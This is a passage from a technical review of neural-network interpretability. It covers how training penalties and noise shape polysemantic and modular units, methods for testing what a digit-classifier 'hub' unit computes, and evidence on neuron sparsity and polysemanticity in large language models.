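The starting point mattered even without the negative bias. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic units. With the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit, and five had two. With low rates, many units responded to a large share of the features, even though the networks had two units for every feature and no activation penalty.

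Even the most selective networks kept about 65 polysemantic units that responded to most features. The number of these units followed the size of the compressed input, with 33 units for 32 input numbers and 130 for 128. They were not chance collisions, which would respond to two features each, although the collision formula predicts a number close to 65, since 512²/(4 × 1,024) = 64. Jermyn and colleagues found that these units mainly helped adjust the network's confidence in its answers.

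The chance collisions described earlier require negative activations, which a ReLU unit cannot produce. If two features both activate a ReLU unit, its activation alone cannot show which one is present. This probably explains why Jermyn and colleagues did not find pairs of features sharing units.

### Why sparse firing can still leave a unit with several meanings

A known argument against relying on sparse firing is that the loss function can favour a mixed unit. Classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct answer, which rises steeply as that probability approaches zero.

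Suppose there are four equally common inputs, each with its own correct answer, and the layer has a single unit that is either on or off. Such a layer fires as sparsely as possible without being silent. If the unit fires for only one input, the network can identify that input with certainty but has to guess among three answers for the others. If it fires for two inputs, the network always has to guess between two answers.

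| The unit fires for | Average cross-entropy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One input | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Two inputs | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Cross-entropy is lower when the unit has two meanings, because a moderate amount of information about every input is better than complete information about only one. Squared error is the same in both cases. An activation penalty would favour the selective unit, which fires half as often, but λ would have to exceed about 0.52 to outweigh the difference in cross-entropy.

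This example has fewer units than inputs, so it doesn't explain mixing in a layer with spare units. It does show that sparse activations don't guarantee that each unit has a single meaning. Lecomte and colleagues trained their autoencoders with squared error, and Jermyn and colleagues used it for their networks too, so neither set of experiments tested this effect.

### Noise that grows with activity

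Neural noise can also separate features rather than mix them. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with four inputs and four outputs. Each output was a different nonlinear function of its own input, so an ideal network would contain four separate modules. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 units, far more than the task required.

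The noise had a fixed size in some experiments and grew with a unit's activation in others. Noise also grows with activity in biological neurons, where the variance of the firing rate is often roughly proportional to its mean, a relationship called Poisson-like.

One can calculate the effect of such noise on a network with one hidden layer. Noise in unit k reaches each output multiplied by an outgoing weight. If its variance is σ²|hₖ|ᵅ, it increases the expected squared error by

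σ² Σₖ ‖vₖ‖₂² |hₖ|ᵅ.

Training with noise therefore acts like a penalty on the squared outgoing weights multiplied by a power of the activation.

| Noise | α | Implied penalty on a unit | Separate modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 0 | Squared outgoing weights | No |
| Poisson-like | 1 | Squared outgoing weights × activation | Yes |
| Proportional to activation | 2 | Squared outgoing weights × squared activation | Yes |

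The first row is an ordinary L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. Qian and colleagues also tested this penalty directly in the deep network, where it did not produce modules. As in the tied autoencoder, rotating the units' activity to mix the inputs does not change an L2 penalty.

When noise grows with activity, mixing features unnecessarily increases the error in a network's output. Suppose an output needs x₁, but the network computes it by subtracting a unit that represents x₂ from one that represents x₁ + x₂. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the two units have activations of 3 and 2. If each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of its activation, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36. For a unit that represented x₁ alone, it would be 0.1.

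Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and added the implied penalty to the loss, summed over all layers. This penalty also produced modules, whichever power of the activation it used. A plain penalty on squared activations produced modules too, but left some units permanently silent. The combined penalty barely suppresses the activation of a unit with tiny outgoing weights, so the unit can become useful again later.

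The combined penalty also limits the rescaling that makes a plain activation penalty ineffective. Doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the α = 2 penalty unchanged. The same change halves the Poisson-like penalty, which therefore favours large activations and small outgoing weights, the opposite of what a plain activation penalty favours.

Lange and colleagues found that dropout increased modularity in digit classifiers, and it also produced modules here. Qian and colleagues explain that switching off a random unit is like adding noise proportional to its activation.

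Modules appeared only when the dataset had enough examples for the network to learn that an output does not depend on the other inputs. The number of examples needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

Units in separate modules can also serve several outputs. In one experiment, two of the outputs each needed a combination of the same two functions. The network computed the functions in separate modules and combined them only in the last layer. Units carrying one function therefore fed both outputs without mixing the functions, just as a digit hub could serve many classes while detecting only one stroke.

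### What makes the results differ

The three sets of experiments differ in more than the type of penalty.

| | Features present together | What limits activity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecomte and colleagues | Never | L1 on activations, identical to L1 on weights | About n²/(4m) units with two features |
| Jermyn and colleagues | About 8 of 512 | L1 on activations or a negative starting bias | Mostly selective units |
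| Qian and colleagues | All four inputs | Noise or a penalty on weights times activity | Separate modules |

Features that never appear together can share a unit without interfering only if a later step can separate them, as the output ReLU does in the tied autoencoder. Qian and colleagues trained a linear network with Poisson-like noise and four inputs, only one of which was nonzero at a time. Each input still ended up with its own group of units. With no ReLU at the output, a unit that responded to two inputs would send both signals to each output it fed, and other units would have to cancel the unwanted one.

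When features occasionally appear together, sharing a unit causes errors, so training has a reason to separate them. But features that appear together very often can still end up mixed, and *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that this happens in sparse autoencoders. According to the paper, the mixing depends on how often both features are present, not on whether they are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present in 90 per cent of inputs are uncorrelated, but they appear together in 81 per cent of inputs.

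An activation penalty can favour such a merger. Suppose two features always appear together with a value of 1, and each unit's outgoing weights have a norm of 1. Two separate units have a total activation of 2, while a single unit with outgoing weights of 0.71 to both outputs needs an activation of only 1.41. Merging therefore lowers the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ without causing any error.

Mixing therefore need not steadily rise or fall as features co-occur more often. Jermyn and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied how common the features were. The share of monosemantic units was highest when each feature was present in about 3 per cent of inputs. It fell to almost zero when about 128 features appeared at once, twice the number of values in the compressed input. At that point the input no longer contained enough information to recover each feature exactly. The share was also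 lower when features were rarer, because under the training schedule the negative biases had mostly decayed before the network had seen enough examples of each feature.

When several solutions have the same loss, the starting weights, biases and learning rate determine which one training reaches. If a unit happens to mix features early in training, an L1 penalty can make that mixing permanent. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that adjusting the training process, for example by splitting a mixed unit into two slightly different copies, might undo this mixing without adding units to the original design.

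Digit images contain both kinds of feature pairs that are prone to mixing. Each image shows a single numeral, so the crossbar of a 7 and the lower loop of a 6 never appear together, while the upper and lower halves of a 3 nearly always do. But the networks of Dixit and colleagues had hidden ReLU units and penalties on weights, so the crossbar and the loop could not share a unit by having opposite signs. If one unit fired for both, the network would need other units to distinguish a 6 from a 7. Even if the collision formula applied, it would predict an average of only 0.5 mixed units for 20 strokes in 200 units, too few to explain several polysemantic hubs.

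## How to test what a hub unit computes

A vertical strip in a contribution map shows that a unit matters to several digits, but not whether it detects something they share. Suppose a unit has large entries for 4, 7 and 9, and a second map, made with mean ablation, has already shown that it is neither constant nor a suppressor. Three digits are too few for the cut-off proposed earlier, but they keep the example short, and the same tests work for broader hubs.

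The unit may detect a single stroke, the long downstroke on the right of the 4, 7 and 9. Or it may be a mixture that fires on three unrelated parts: the right-hand tip of the 4's crossbar, the left-hand end of the 7's top bar and the hook at the foot of the 9. If both versions have an activation of about 2 on these digits and the same outgoing weights, they look the same on the map.

| Test | Expected from a shared stroke | Expected from a mixture | Where researchers have run it |
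|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect exciting images within each digit | Activation follows the downstroke in all three | Activation follows a different part in each | Photograph classifiers, language models |
| Trace the activation back to its causes | Same pixels in all three | Different pixels in each | Photograph classifiers, a language model |
| Compare activation with contribution | Unit also fires on 1s, but lowers their score | Unit also fires on 3s and 5s, but lowers their scores | Photograph classifiers |
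| Compare activation ranges | Ranges overlap when downstrokes match | Ranges may differ | Language models |
| Split the unit and retrain | Copies stay alike, or one dies | Copies take over different parts | Only proposed |
| Retrain from other random starts | The same detector returns | The same combination rarely returns | Photograph classifiers, language models |

There appears to be no published result from any of these tests on the hubs of a regularised digit classifier.

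### Which images excite the unit

The simplest test is to sort the images of each digit by the unit's activation. If the unit detects the downstroke, the 4s that activate it most should have longer or darker downstrokes than other 4s, and likewise for the 7s and 9s. If it responds to a mixture of features, its activation should instead vary with the crossbar in 4s, the top bar in 7s and the hook in 9s.

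A thick pen can distort this comparison because it darkens every stroke. The mixture's activation would then also rise with the darkness of the downstroke, so the mixture could look like a downstroke detector. The comparison should therefore use images with similar amounts of ink.

Looking only at a unit's strongest activations can also hide that it responds to a mixture of inputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons in a language model with the features of transcoders, which are trained separately to stand in for a layer. The neurons were about as interpretable as the transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably less so when samples came from the whole range of activations. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that the inputs become more uniform as activation rises. Tests of the digit hub should therefore include images that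 excite it only moderately.

The opposite mistake is to call a unit polysemantic because its feature is unfamiliar. A comment on *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a unit that tracks entropy. It responds both to heat and to the mixing of two gases, so someone who doesn't know about entropy might think it is polysemantic.

Editing the images gives stronger evidence. If erasing the downstroke stops the unit activating on 4s, 7s and 9s, but erasing the same amount of ink elsewhere does not, then all three digits activate the unit through the downstroke.

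Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, combined inspection with image edits on ResNet-50, a photograph classifier. They took the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each channel (a filter, in this report's terms), grouped them into two to five clusters and calculated a polysemanticity index. The index is the product of three scores, which measure how well the clusters separate, how closely they match the class labels and how clearly a vision-language model can name them. Inserting a patch that matched one of a channel's clusters raised the channel's activation more than inserting a control patch did.

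The index would be misleading for a hub unit in the digit network. Every hidden unit in that network takes the whole image as input, so its patches would be whole digits. These would probably cluster into 4s, 7s and 9s even if the same downstroke excited the unit in all of them. The clusters would then match the labels, and a unit that detects one shared stroke would score as polysemantic.

Gupta and Kumar calibrate the separation score by comparing it with scores for randomly rotated copies of the data, but rotation doesn't change the distances the score depends on. Apart from random variation in the clustering, every channel should therefore look no better separated than chance.

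### Tracing the activation back to its causes

One can cluster the reasons a unit fired instead of the images themselves. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) did this in *PURE* for neurons in the next-to-last layer of three ResNets. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most and estimated how much every neuron in the layer below contributed to its activation on each image. They then clustered these sets of contributions and treated each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron, without retraining the network. One neuron split into a virtual neuron for hairy dogs and another for mazes.

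Their estimate multiplies each lower activation by the slope of the neuron's activation with respect to it. In a digit network with one hidden layer, the layer below consists of pixels, and the slope for a pixel is simply its incoming weight. When the unit fires, pixel i therefore contributes

wᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is its brightness.

One can average the contributions separately over 4s, 7s and 9s and compare the three pictures. If the unit detects the downstroke, the pictures should be nearly the same, with cosine similarities close to 1. If the unit responds to a mixture of features, the pictures should highlight different places, with similarities close to 0.

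Dreyer and colleagues used a clustering algorithm that returns a preset number of clusters, so finding two clusters doesn't show that a neuron has two features. They therefore also measured how far apart the clusters' images were, and found that they were better separated than when they clustered the activations of the neuron's whole layer.

In the digit network, small shifts in position can make a unit falsely appear to mix features. If the downstroke of a typical 9 lies two pixels to the left of the downstroke of a 4, the two may excite the unit through different pixels even though a person would call them the same stroke. Blurring the pictures before comparing them would reduce this problem.

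Tigges and colleagues applied a similar idea to a language model, but also considered how later neurons used each neuron's output. Most neurons had either one group of causes and effects or one group that mattered far more than the others. The researchers still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

### Comparing activation with contribution

A unit can be very active on a digit and still lower that digit's score. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) studied this difference between a unit's activity and its effect on the output in ResNet-50, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For each image, they used Integrated Gradients to calculate how much every channel contributed to the highest class score. This method adds up a unit's effect on the output along a path from a baseline input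 to the real one, which they divided into ten steps.

At every layer examined, most of the contributions came from a smaller share of channels than most of the activations did. Many active channels therefore had little effect on the answer. Within a channel, the positive and negative contributions from different parts of the image rose and fell together in early layers, but less so in later ones.

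In a digit network with one hidden layer, this calculation reduces to activation times outgoing weight if the baseline activation is zero. Suppose the imagined hub's outgoing weight is 0.5 for the digits 4, 7 and 9, and −0.4 for every other digit. The table shows the hub's activation on each digit and its effect on that digit's score.

| Digit | Activation, shared stroke | Effect on own score | Activation, mixture | Effect on own score |
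|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 9 | 2 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| 0, 2, 6, 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit's positive contributions are the same whether it is a downstroke detector or a mixture, so they don't help tell the two apart. The digits that activate the unit but have their scores lowered by it are more informative. A downstroke detector also fires on some 1s, while a mixture fires on 3s and 5s, which often have ink at the upper left and lower left. Other units have to offset these negative contributions.

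This evidence is only suggestive, because a mixture could happen to include a part found in 1s. The choice of output also matters. The suppressor described earlier helps the network recognise the other nine digits by lowering the score for 1, but it contributes nothing to the highest score on any correctly classified image, so Melander and colleagues' measure would miss it. They chose a single output because keeping every class score for every image and channel would have produced too much data to manage. A digit network has only ten scores, so one can keep them all.

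Melander and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to find modes, which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together. The modes reconstructed the contributions well (average R² of 0.85). Removing the top 2 per cent of channels from the two modes most relevant to the class "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only these channels, the network could recognise only the target class. Disabling a class also required removing fewer channels when the channels were grouped by contribution than when they were grouped by activation.

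These groups can also serve several classes. Two modes associated with violins picked out features such as shiny wood and hands in photographs from different classes, much as a digit hub might pick out a downstroke. But this evidence comes from only a few images. The modes also include only positive contributions, so they leave out channels that lower a score.

### Whether activation ranges carry different meanings

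A mixed unit might respond to each of its features with a different strength. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested this idea in language models that classified texts by topic or emotion. For each neuron and class, they defined a range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean activation. They then tried to make the model fail on one class by setting selected neurons to zero, either on all inputs or only when the activation fell within that class's range.

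The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for a task with four news topics and one with 14 kinds of encyclopedia article.

| Model and task | Target class, whole neuron | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, articles | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
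| Llama, articles | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Targeting a range did about as much damage to the chosen class and less to the others. But in Llama the other classes still lost about half to two-thirds of their accuracy, which means many of the ranges must have overlapped. Overlap is to be expected when ranges are five standard deviations wide. If two classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread and means two standard deviations apart, 69 per cent of one class's activations fall within the other's range.

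Haider and colleagues also found neurons whose distributions overlapped completely. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* reports more generally that a neuron's categories overlap across its range.

To test whether the digit hub is a mixture, one can compare its activations on 4s, 7s and 9s whose downstrokes have the same length and darkness. If the differences between digits disappear, the separate activation ranges probably reflect one feature that varies in strength. The ranges alone don't settle the question, because a downstroke detector could also have separate ranges. If 7s have longer downstrokes than 9s, and 9s have longer ones than 4s, its typical activations on 7s, 9s and 4s could be 3, 2 and 1. A mixture's ranges could overlap completely if each of its parts produced an activation of 2.

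The score of Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) has the same problem. It measures how distinct a neuron's activation distributions are for different concepts, but does not identify the cause of the separation.

Haider and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it is salient for more than one concept. They treated the 30 per cent of neurons with the highest activations for each class as salient, then measured how much these sets overlapped. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent, whereas random sets of the same size would overlap by 30 per cent on average.

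This definition is too broad for this question. A neuron that responds to words about films could be salient for both kinds of review, although it has one meaning. Even a neuron with the same high activation on every input would count as polysemantic. The downstroke detector would also count, simply because 4, 7 and 9 are different classes.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* uses a stricter definition, which also requires that changing the neuron's activation affects behaviour related to both concepts. This excludes neurons that don't affect behaviour, but the downstroke detector would still qualify if the concepts were "4" and "9", so the concepts have to be strokes or other visual features rather than class labels.

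Ait Hou and Hwa avoided this problem by measuring word form and meaning separately. They trained simple classifiers to predict either a word or its meaning from groups of GPT-2 neurons. Classifiers using neurons whose activations hardly differed between two meanings of a word predicted the meaning correctly 41.9 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while those using neurons that differed strongly were right 91.1 per cent of the time. With either group, the classifiers identified the word itself about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers chose the groups by how much their activations differed between meanings, so part of the gap in predicting meaning was to be expected.

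The equivalent test for the digit hub would be to predict both the downstroke's strength and the digit from the hub's activation. If the hub detects downstrokes, its activation should predict their strength but do little to distinguish 4s, 7s and 9s with similar downstrokes.

### Splitting the unit

The tests so far examine a finished network, but *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes changing the network to see whether a mixed unit can separate. The proposal is to duplicate the unit, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that their combined output stays the same, add a little noise to the incoming weights and train for a few more steps. If the unit represented two unrelated features, each copy might take over one. The post presents this as a hope and reports no experiment.

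The imagined hub would need three copies, one for each part of the suspected mixture, each with outgoing weights a third as large as the original's. If the hub is a mixture, separating the copies could reduce the error by letting each one support just one digit. If it detects a downstroke, training is less likely to separate them, because all three digits benefit from the same stroke.

A mixture may, by chance, fail to separate. Suppose a mixture has three parts, the unit is split into three copies, and each part ends up in the copy that starts with the largest weight for it, as features do in the tied autoencoder. All three parts then end up in the same copy one time in nine, and in three different copies only two times in nine. One should therefore repeat the split several times with new noise. If the repeats are independent, all three parts stay together in three successive splits about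 1 time in 700.

The L1 penalty can also affect the result because it favours one unit over several copies. Two of the three copies may die before they separate, and someone could then mistake a mixture for a shared stroke. Turning the penalty off during the extra training would avoid this.

Conversely, a shared-stroke detector may separate into more specific versions, one for the slanting downstroke of a 7 and another for the straighter one of a 4. Cammarata's car neurons similarly became more specific in larger networks. Separation is therefore evidence of a mixture only if the copies respond to unrelated parts, and checking this requires inspecting them again. Splitting a unit known to detect one stroke would show how much the copies diverge without a mixture.

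### Retraining from other random starts

As Shi and colleagues point out, a unit's responses to several features do not by themselves show why those features share it. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the finished network contains enough information to identify mixing that arose by chance. Retraining with the same data and penalty but new starting weights provides more evidence, because a useful shared feature should recur, while a chance combination should do so only rarely.

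If each of the three parts is assigned at random to one of 200 units, the chance that all three share a unit is 1 in 40,000. If the penalty leaves only five working units and the parts are assigned among those, the chance rises to 1 in 25. The chance that at least one of ten new networks has the same combination is then about a third. A single recurrence is therefore weak evidence in networks with few working units, which are the networks where hubs occur.

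The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so one has to find the matching unit in each new network. Comparing the pictures of pixel contributions would identify the same detector more reliably than comparing columns of the contribution map.

Researchers have compared networks trained from different random starts, though not to separate shared features from mixtures. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) matched the units of ImageNet classifiers and found that only some features reappeared reliably. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs.

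A unit that recurs regularly across random starts is unlikely to have arisen by chance, but it may still detect a mixture of features rather than a single one. If merging features lowers the weight penalty, the same mixture can form from every start.

A useful shared feature may also fail to reappear in another network, so a missing match is only weak evidence of a mixture. One network could detect the whole downstroke with a single unit, while another detects its upper and lower halves with separate units. L2 regularisation could also spread the feature across several duplicate units, so that none of them stands out as a hub.

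Dixit and colleagues ran ten trials for each type of digit network. If those trials had different random starts and the trained weights still exist, one could trace the hubs' activations back to the pixels and check whether the same detectors recur across trials, without training new networks.

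## Whether hubs and mixed neurons appear in large language models

A hub in a language model would be a unit that contributes strongly to many tasks, such as adding numbers, recognising German and naming capital cities. Dixit and colleagues found one in Mixtral 8x7B, using the same method as for the digit classifiers. But this hub is an expert, a sub-network with many neurons, so single neurons may not behave the same way.

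### One expert that every task needs

Mixtral has 32 layers with eight experts in each, and a router sends every token (a word or part of a word) to two of the eight. Dixit and colleagues treated all 256 experts as units and measured each one's contribution to nine tasks: addition, subtraction, multiplication, identifying each of five languages, and naming capital cities. They sampled 1,000 orderings, which took just under nine days on one processor. Each task had at most 30 questions, and the language tasks had 15, so one answer could change a task's accuracy by 3 to 7 points. Small contributions may therefore be unreliable.

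One expert contributed strongly to arithmetic, language and factual knowledge. Removing it lowered the average accuracy over the nine tasks by 16 per cent from 87.8 per cent, whereas removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference. Dixit and colleagues place this expert in the "first layer", which is probably the second, because they count from zero and say that this layer does not receive the input.

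This expert has the strength and breadth of a hub, but it might only supply a nearly constant signal, like the constant unit described earlier. Dixit and colleagues removed an expert by omitting its output, which is equivalent to setting it to zero. Replacing the output with its mean would test this possibility.

Experts near the input were generally less specialised. In the first six layers, the experts' contributions to any two tasks were highly correlated. In the remaining 26 layers, the correlation was still high between tasks of the same kind, such as identifying French and identifying Italian, but much lower between arithmetic and language tasks. An early expert can affect every task by doing something basic, such as helping to represent the words.

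Dixit and colleagues also ranked the experts by their contribution to arithmetic and tested the model on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The intact model solved about 65 per cent of them.

| Experts removed | Effect on GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked expert | Slight rise |
| The lowest 5 | Fall of 4% on average |
| The lowest 70 | Fall of 14% |
| One high-ranked expert | About the same fall as for the lowest 70 |
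| The top 40 | Fall to zero |

The model therefore relies heavily on a minority of its experts. However, the ranking used only arithmetic, so the top 40 may include arithmetic specialists as well as experts needed for every task. Removing them does not show that different tasks rely on the same experts.

According to Dixit and colleagues, Mixtral has 56 billion parameters, so an expert could have up to about 220 million. If half of an expert's neurons handled arithmetic and the other half handled French, the expert would look like a hub, although none of its neurons would be a hub.

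The cause of the concentration is also unknown, because Dixit and colleagues analysed only one trained model and did not compare penalties. Even without a penalty, the router could make one expert dominant by sending it more of the important tokens.

### How few neurons one task needs

Single neurons more closely match the hidden units of a digit classifier. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of sentence openings that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "The parent" and "The parents". For each opening, they measured how much higher the model scored the correct verb form than the incorrect one.

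To rank the neurons, they multiplied the change in each neuron's activation between the two openings by its estimated effect on the verb scores. They left the highest-ranked neurons unchanged and held all the others at their mean activations. About 100 neurons, out of several hundred thousand, were enough to control the choice of verb. With about 200, the gap between the two verb forms' scores was almost as large as in the intact model. When they held only those 200 at their means, the gap almost vanished.

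The result depends on what counts as a unit. Earlier studies counted the individual numbers in each layer's output instead of the neurons. When Arora and colleagues counted this way, they needed about 100 times as many units. Each neuron adds its signal to many of these numbers, so the work of one neuron appears spread over many units.

The number of neurons involved also falls during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that is at least 50 per cent necessary and sufficient for agreement. In most of the models, this group kept shrinking after the model had learned the task, and the important neurons generally stayed the same throughout. Weight decay could be responsible, since it gradually favours solutions that use fewer units. But comparing checkpoints from the same training run cannot separate the effect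 of weight decay from that of longer training.

### Whether different tasks use the same neurons

The agreement result corresponds to one row of a contribution map, in which a few neurons have large entries. Those neurons are hubs only if they also matter for other tasks.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares which parts of several language models matter for different tasks. It measures the overlap between two sets of parts as the number they share divided by the number in at least one of them. For large components such as attention heads, the overlap was substantial in every model, and some pairs of tasks used identical sets. For neurons, it was at most 0.19, except between two closely related collections of exam questions, where it was between 0.35 and 0.56.

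This fits the Mixtral result, since large blocks may be shared even when most of the neurons inside them are not. However, an overlap of 0.19 is not negligible, because two equally large sets with that overlap share about a third of their neurons.

Low overlap does not rule out a few hubs either, because the measure ignores how much each neuron contributes. Suppose every task uses 1,000 neurons, and the same 20 always matter most while the other 980 are different each time. The overlap between any two tasks is then 20/1,980, or about 0.01, even though the model has 20 strong hubs. Finding them would require measuring how much each neuron contributes to each task, and the computation needed rises steeply with the number of units. Measuring this for just 256 experts in Mixtral took nine days.

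### Few neurons per token, but more in larger models

Another way to measure concentration is to count the neurons a model needs for each token. Tigges and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model. For every token, they kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

The selection changes with every token, so the remaining 92.2 per cent of activations do not belong to permanently idle neurons. A neuron that is unimportant for one word may be essential for the next. In the digit classifiers, by contrast, the same units were idle for practically every image. The Qwen result is an example of activation sparsity and does not show that a small fixed group of neurons performs most of the computation.

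inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. But the number they needed went up. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 neurons per token.

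The share fell because the total number of neurons grew faster than the number in use, just as the index of distributed computation can fall when a digit classifier gets wider.

The 7.8 per cent figure also excludes one expert in each layer that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. Including these experts' neurons, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons.

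A router can also make the neurons inside an expert look very selective simply by sending them similar tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens as when the router did, so much of their apparent specialisation came from the sorting.

### How many neurons have more than one meaning

Language model neurons have long been considered polysemantic. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The two studies used different models and tools, so the difference between their results can't be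 attributed entirely to newer models having cleaner neurons.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. A ReLU unit has only one pole because it never outputs a negative number. In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two signals and can be positive or negative. Cammarata counts these two poles separately, so a neuron could represent two unrelated features with opposite signs, like the opposite-sign collisions in the tied autoencoder, and still count as clean.

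| Neuron | Positive activation | Negative activation | Counted by pole | Counted by neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Double quotation mark | Single quotation mark | Two clean poles | One feature, the type of quotation mark |
| B | Dogs | Aeroplanes | Two clean poles | Two unrelated features |
| C | Dogs and aeroplanes | None | One mixed pole | Two unrelated features |

Counting by pole separates B from C. This is reasonable because later layers can tell dogs from aeroplanes by the sign of B's activation, but not by C's. However, it also groups A with B, although only B is polysemantic by the usual definition. If 90 per cent of poles are clean, up to 90 per cent of neurons could have two clean poles, but the count does not show how many of those are like A and how many are like B.

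Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the figure, which also depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of that era. One could count this as one job or several, depending on the cut-off and on how broadly one defines a job.

Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measure is also unlikely to detect neurons like B. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers multiplied by its activation, so a negative activation reverses every sign in the list. B would add something about dogs on one input and something about aeroplanes on another, but never both at once.

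Their "John" neuron also counts as clean by this measure, despite its two unrelated contexts.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests that facts do not normally depend on a single hub, although a neuron that supports many facts could still be a hub if other neurons can take over when it is missing.

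Even the Inception v1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars may not be mixed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now argues that it responds to a V shape common to both. It would then be much like a digit unit that detects a downstroke in 4, 7 and 9.

The same article reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. A high share of neurons could still be clean, because labelling each neuron does not explain how thousands of them work together.

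### Training with mostly zero weights

None of these measurements shows what a weight penalty does in a language model. In the closest experiments, Gao and colleagues trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still perform it. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same overall loss.

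The circuit for closing strings uses two neurons and one attention head. The first neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type. The second activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single mark, like neuron A in the table. The attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

A small circuit may still be connected to the rest of the network. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main parts of the circuit that counts nested brackets have 283. The connections a circuit doesn't use may serve other tasks. Gao and colleagues say that in more complex tasks, concepts are often spread over several parts that also do other work, though much less than in dense models. Forced sparsity therefore made the circuits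 easier to isolate but did not give each task its own units.

A calculation like the one for L1 and L2 suggests why a limit on nonzero weights would favour shared units. Suppose ten outputs need the same feature, which depends on five inputs. Ten separate units would use 60 nonzero weights, while one shared unit would use 15, leaving 45 for other purposes.

| Change to the network | Number of nonzero weights | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
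|---|---|---|---|
| One shared unit replaces ten separate ones | A quarter | Less than a third | Less than a third |
| One unit becomes four identical copies | Four times as many | Twice as high | Unchanged |
| Two features with no common inputs or outputs merge | Unchanged | Never lower | Never lower |

The first row assumes that both penalties cover incoming and outgoing weights. The limit on nonzero weights favours sharing and discourages copies even more strongly than L1 does, but merging unrelated features doesn't reduce the number of nonzero weights needed. The limit should therefore lead to units that several tasks share because they need the same feature, rather than units that combine unrelated features.

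*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), which gives a less favourable account of the same models, compares the circuits they use for differently worded versions of one task. As the weights became sparser, these circuits overlapped more but did not merge into one. The paper suggests that polysemanticity rises with sparsity, and that the model may be reusing mixed neurons in several redundant circuits.

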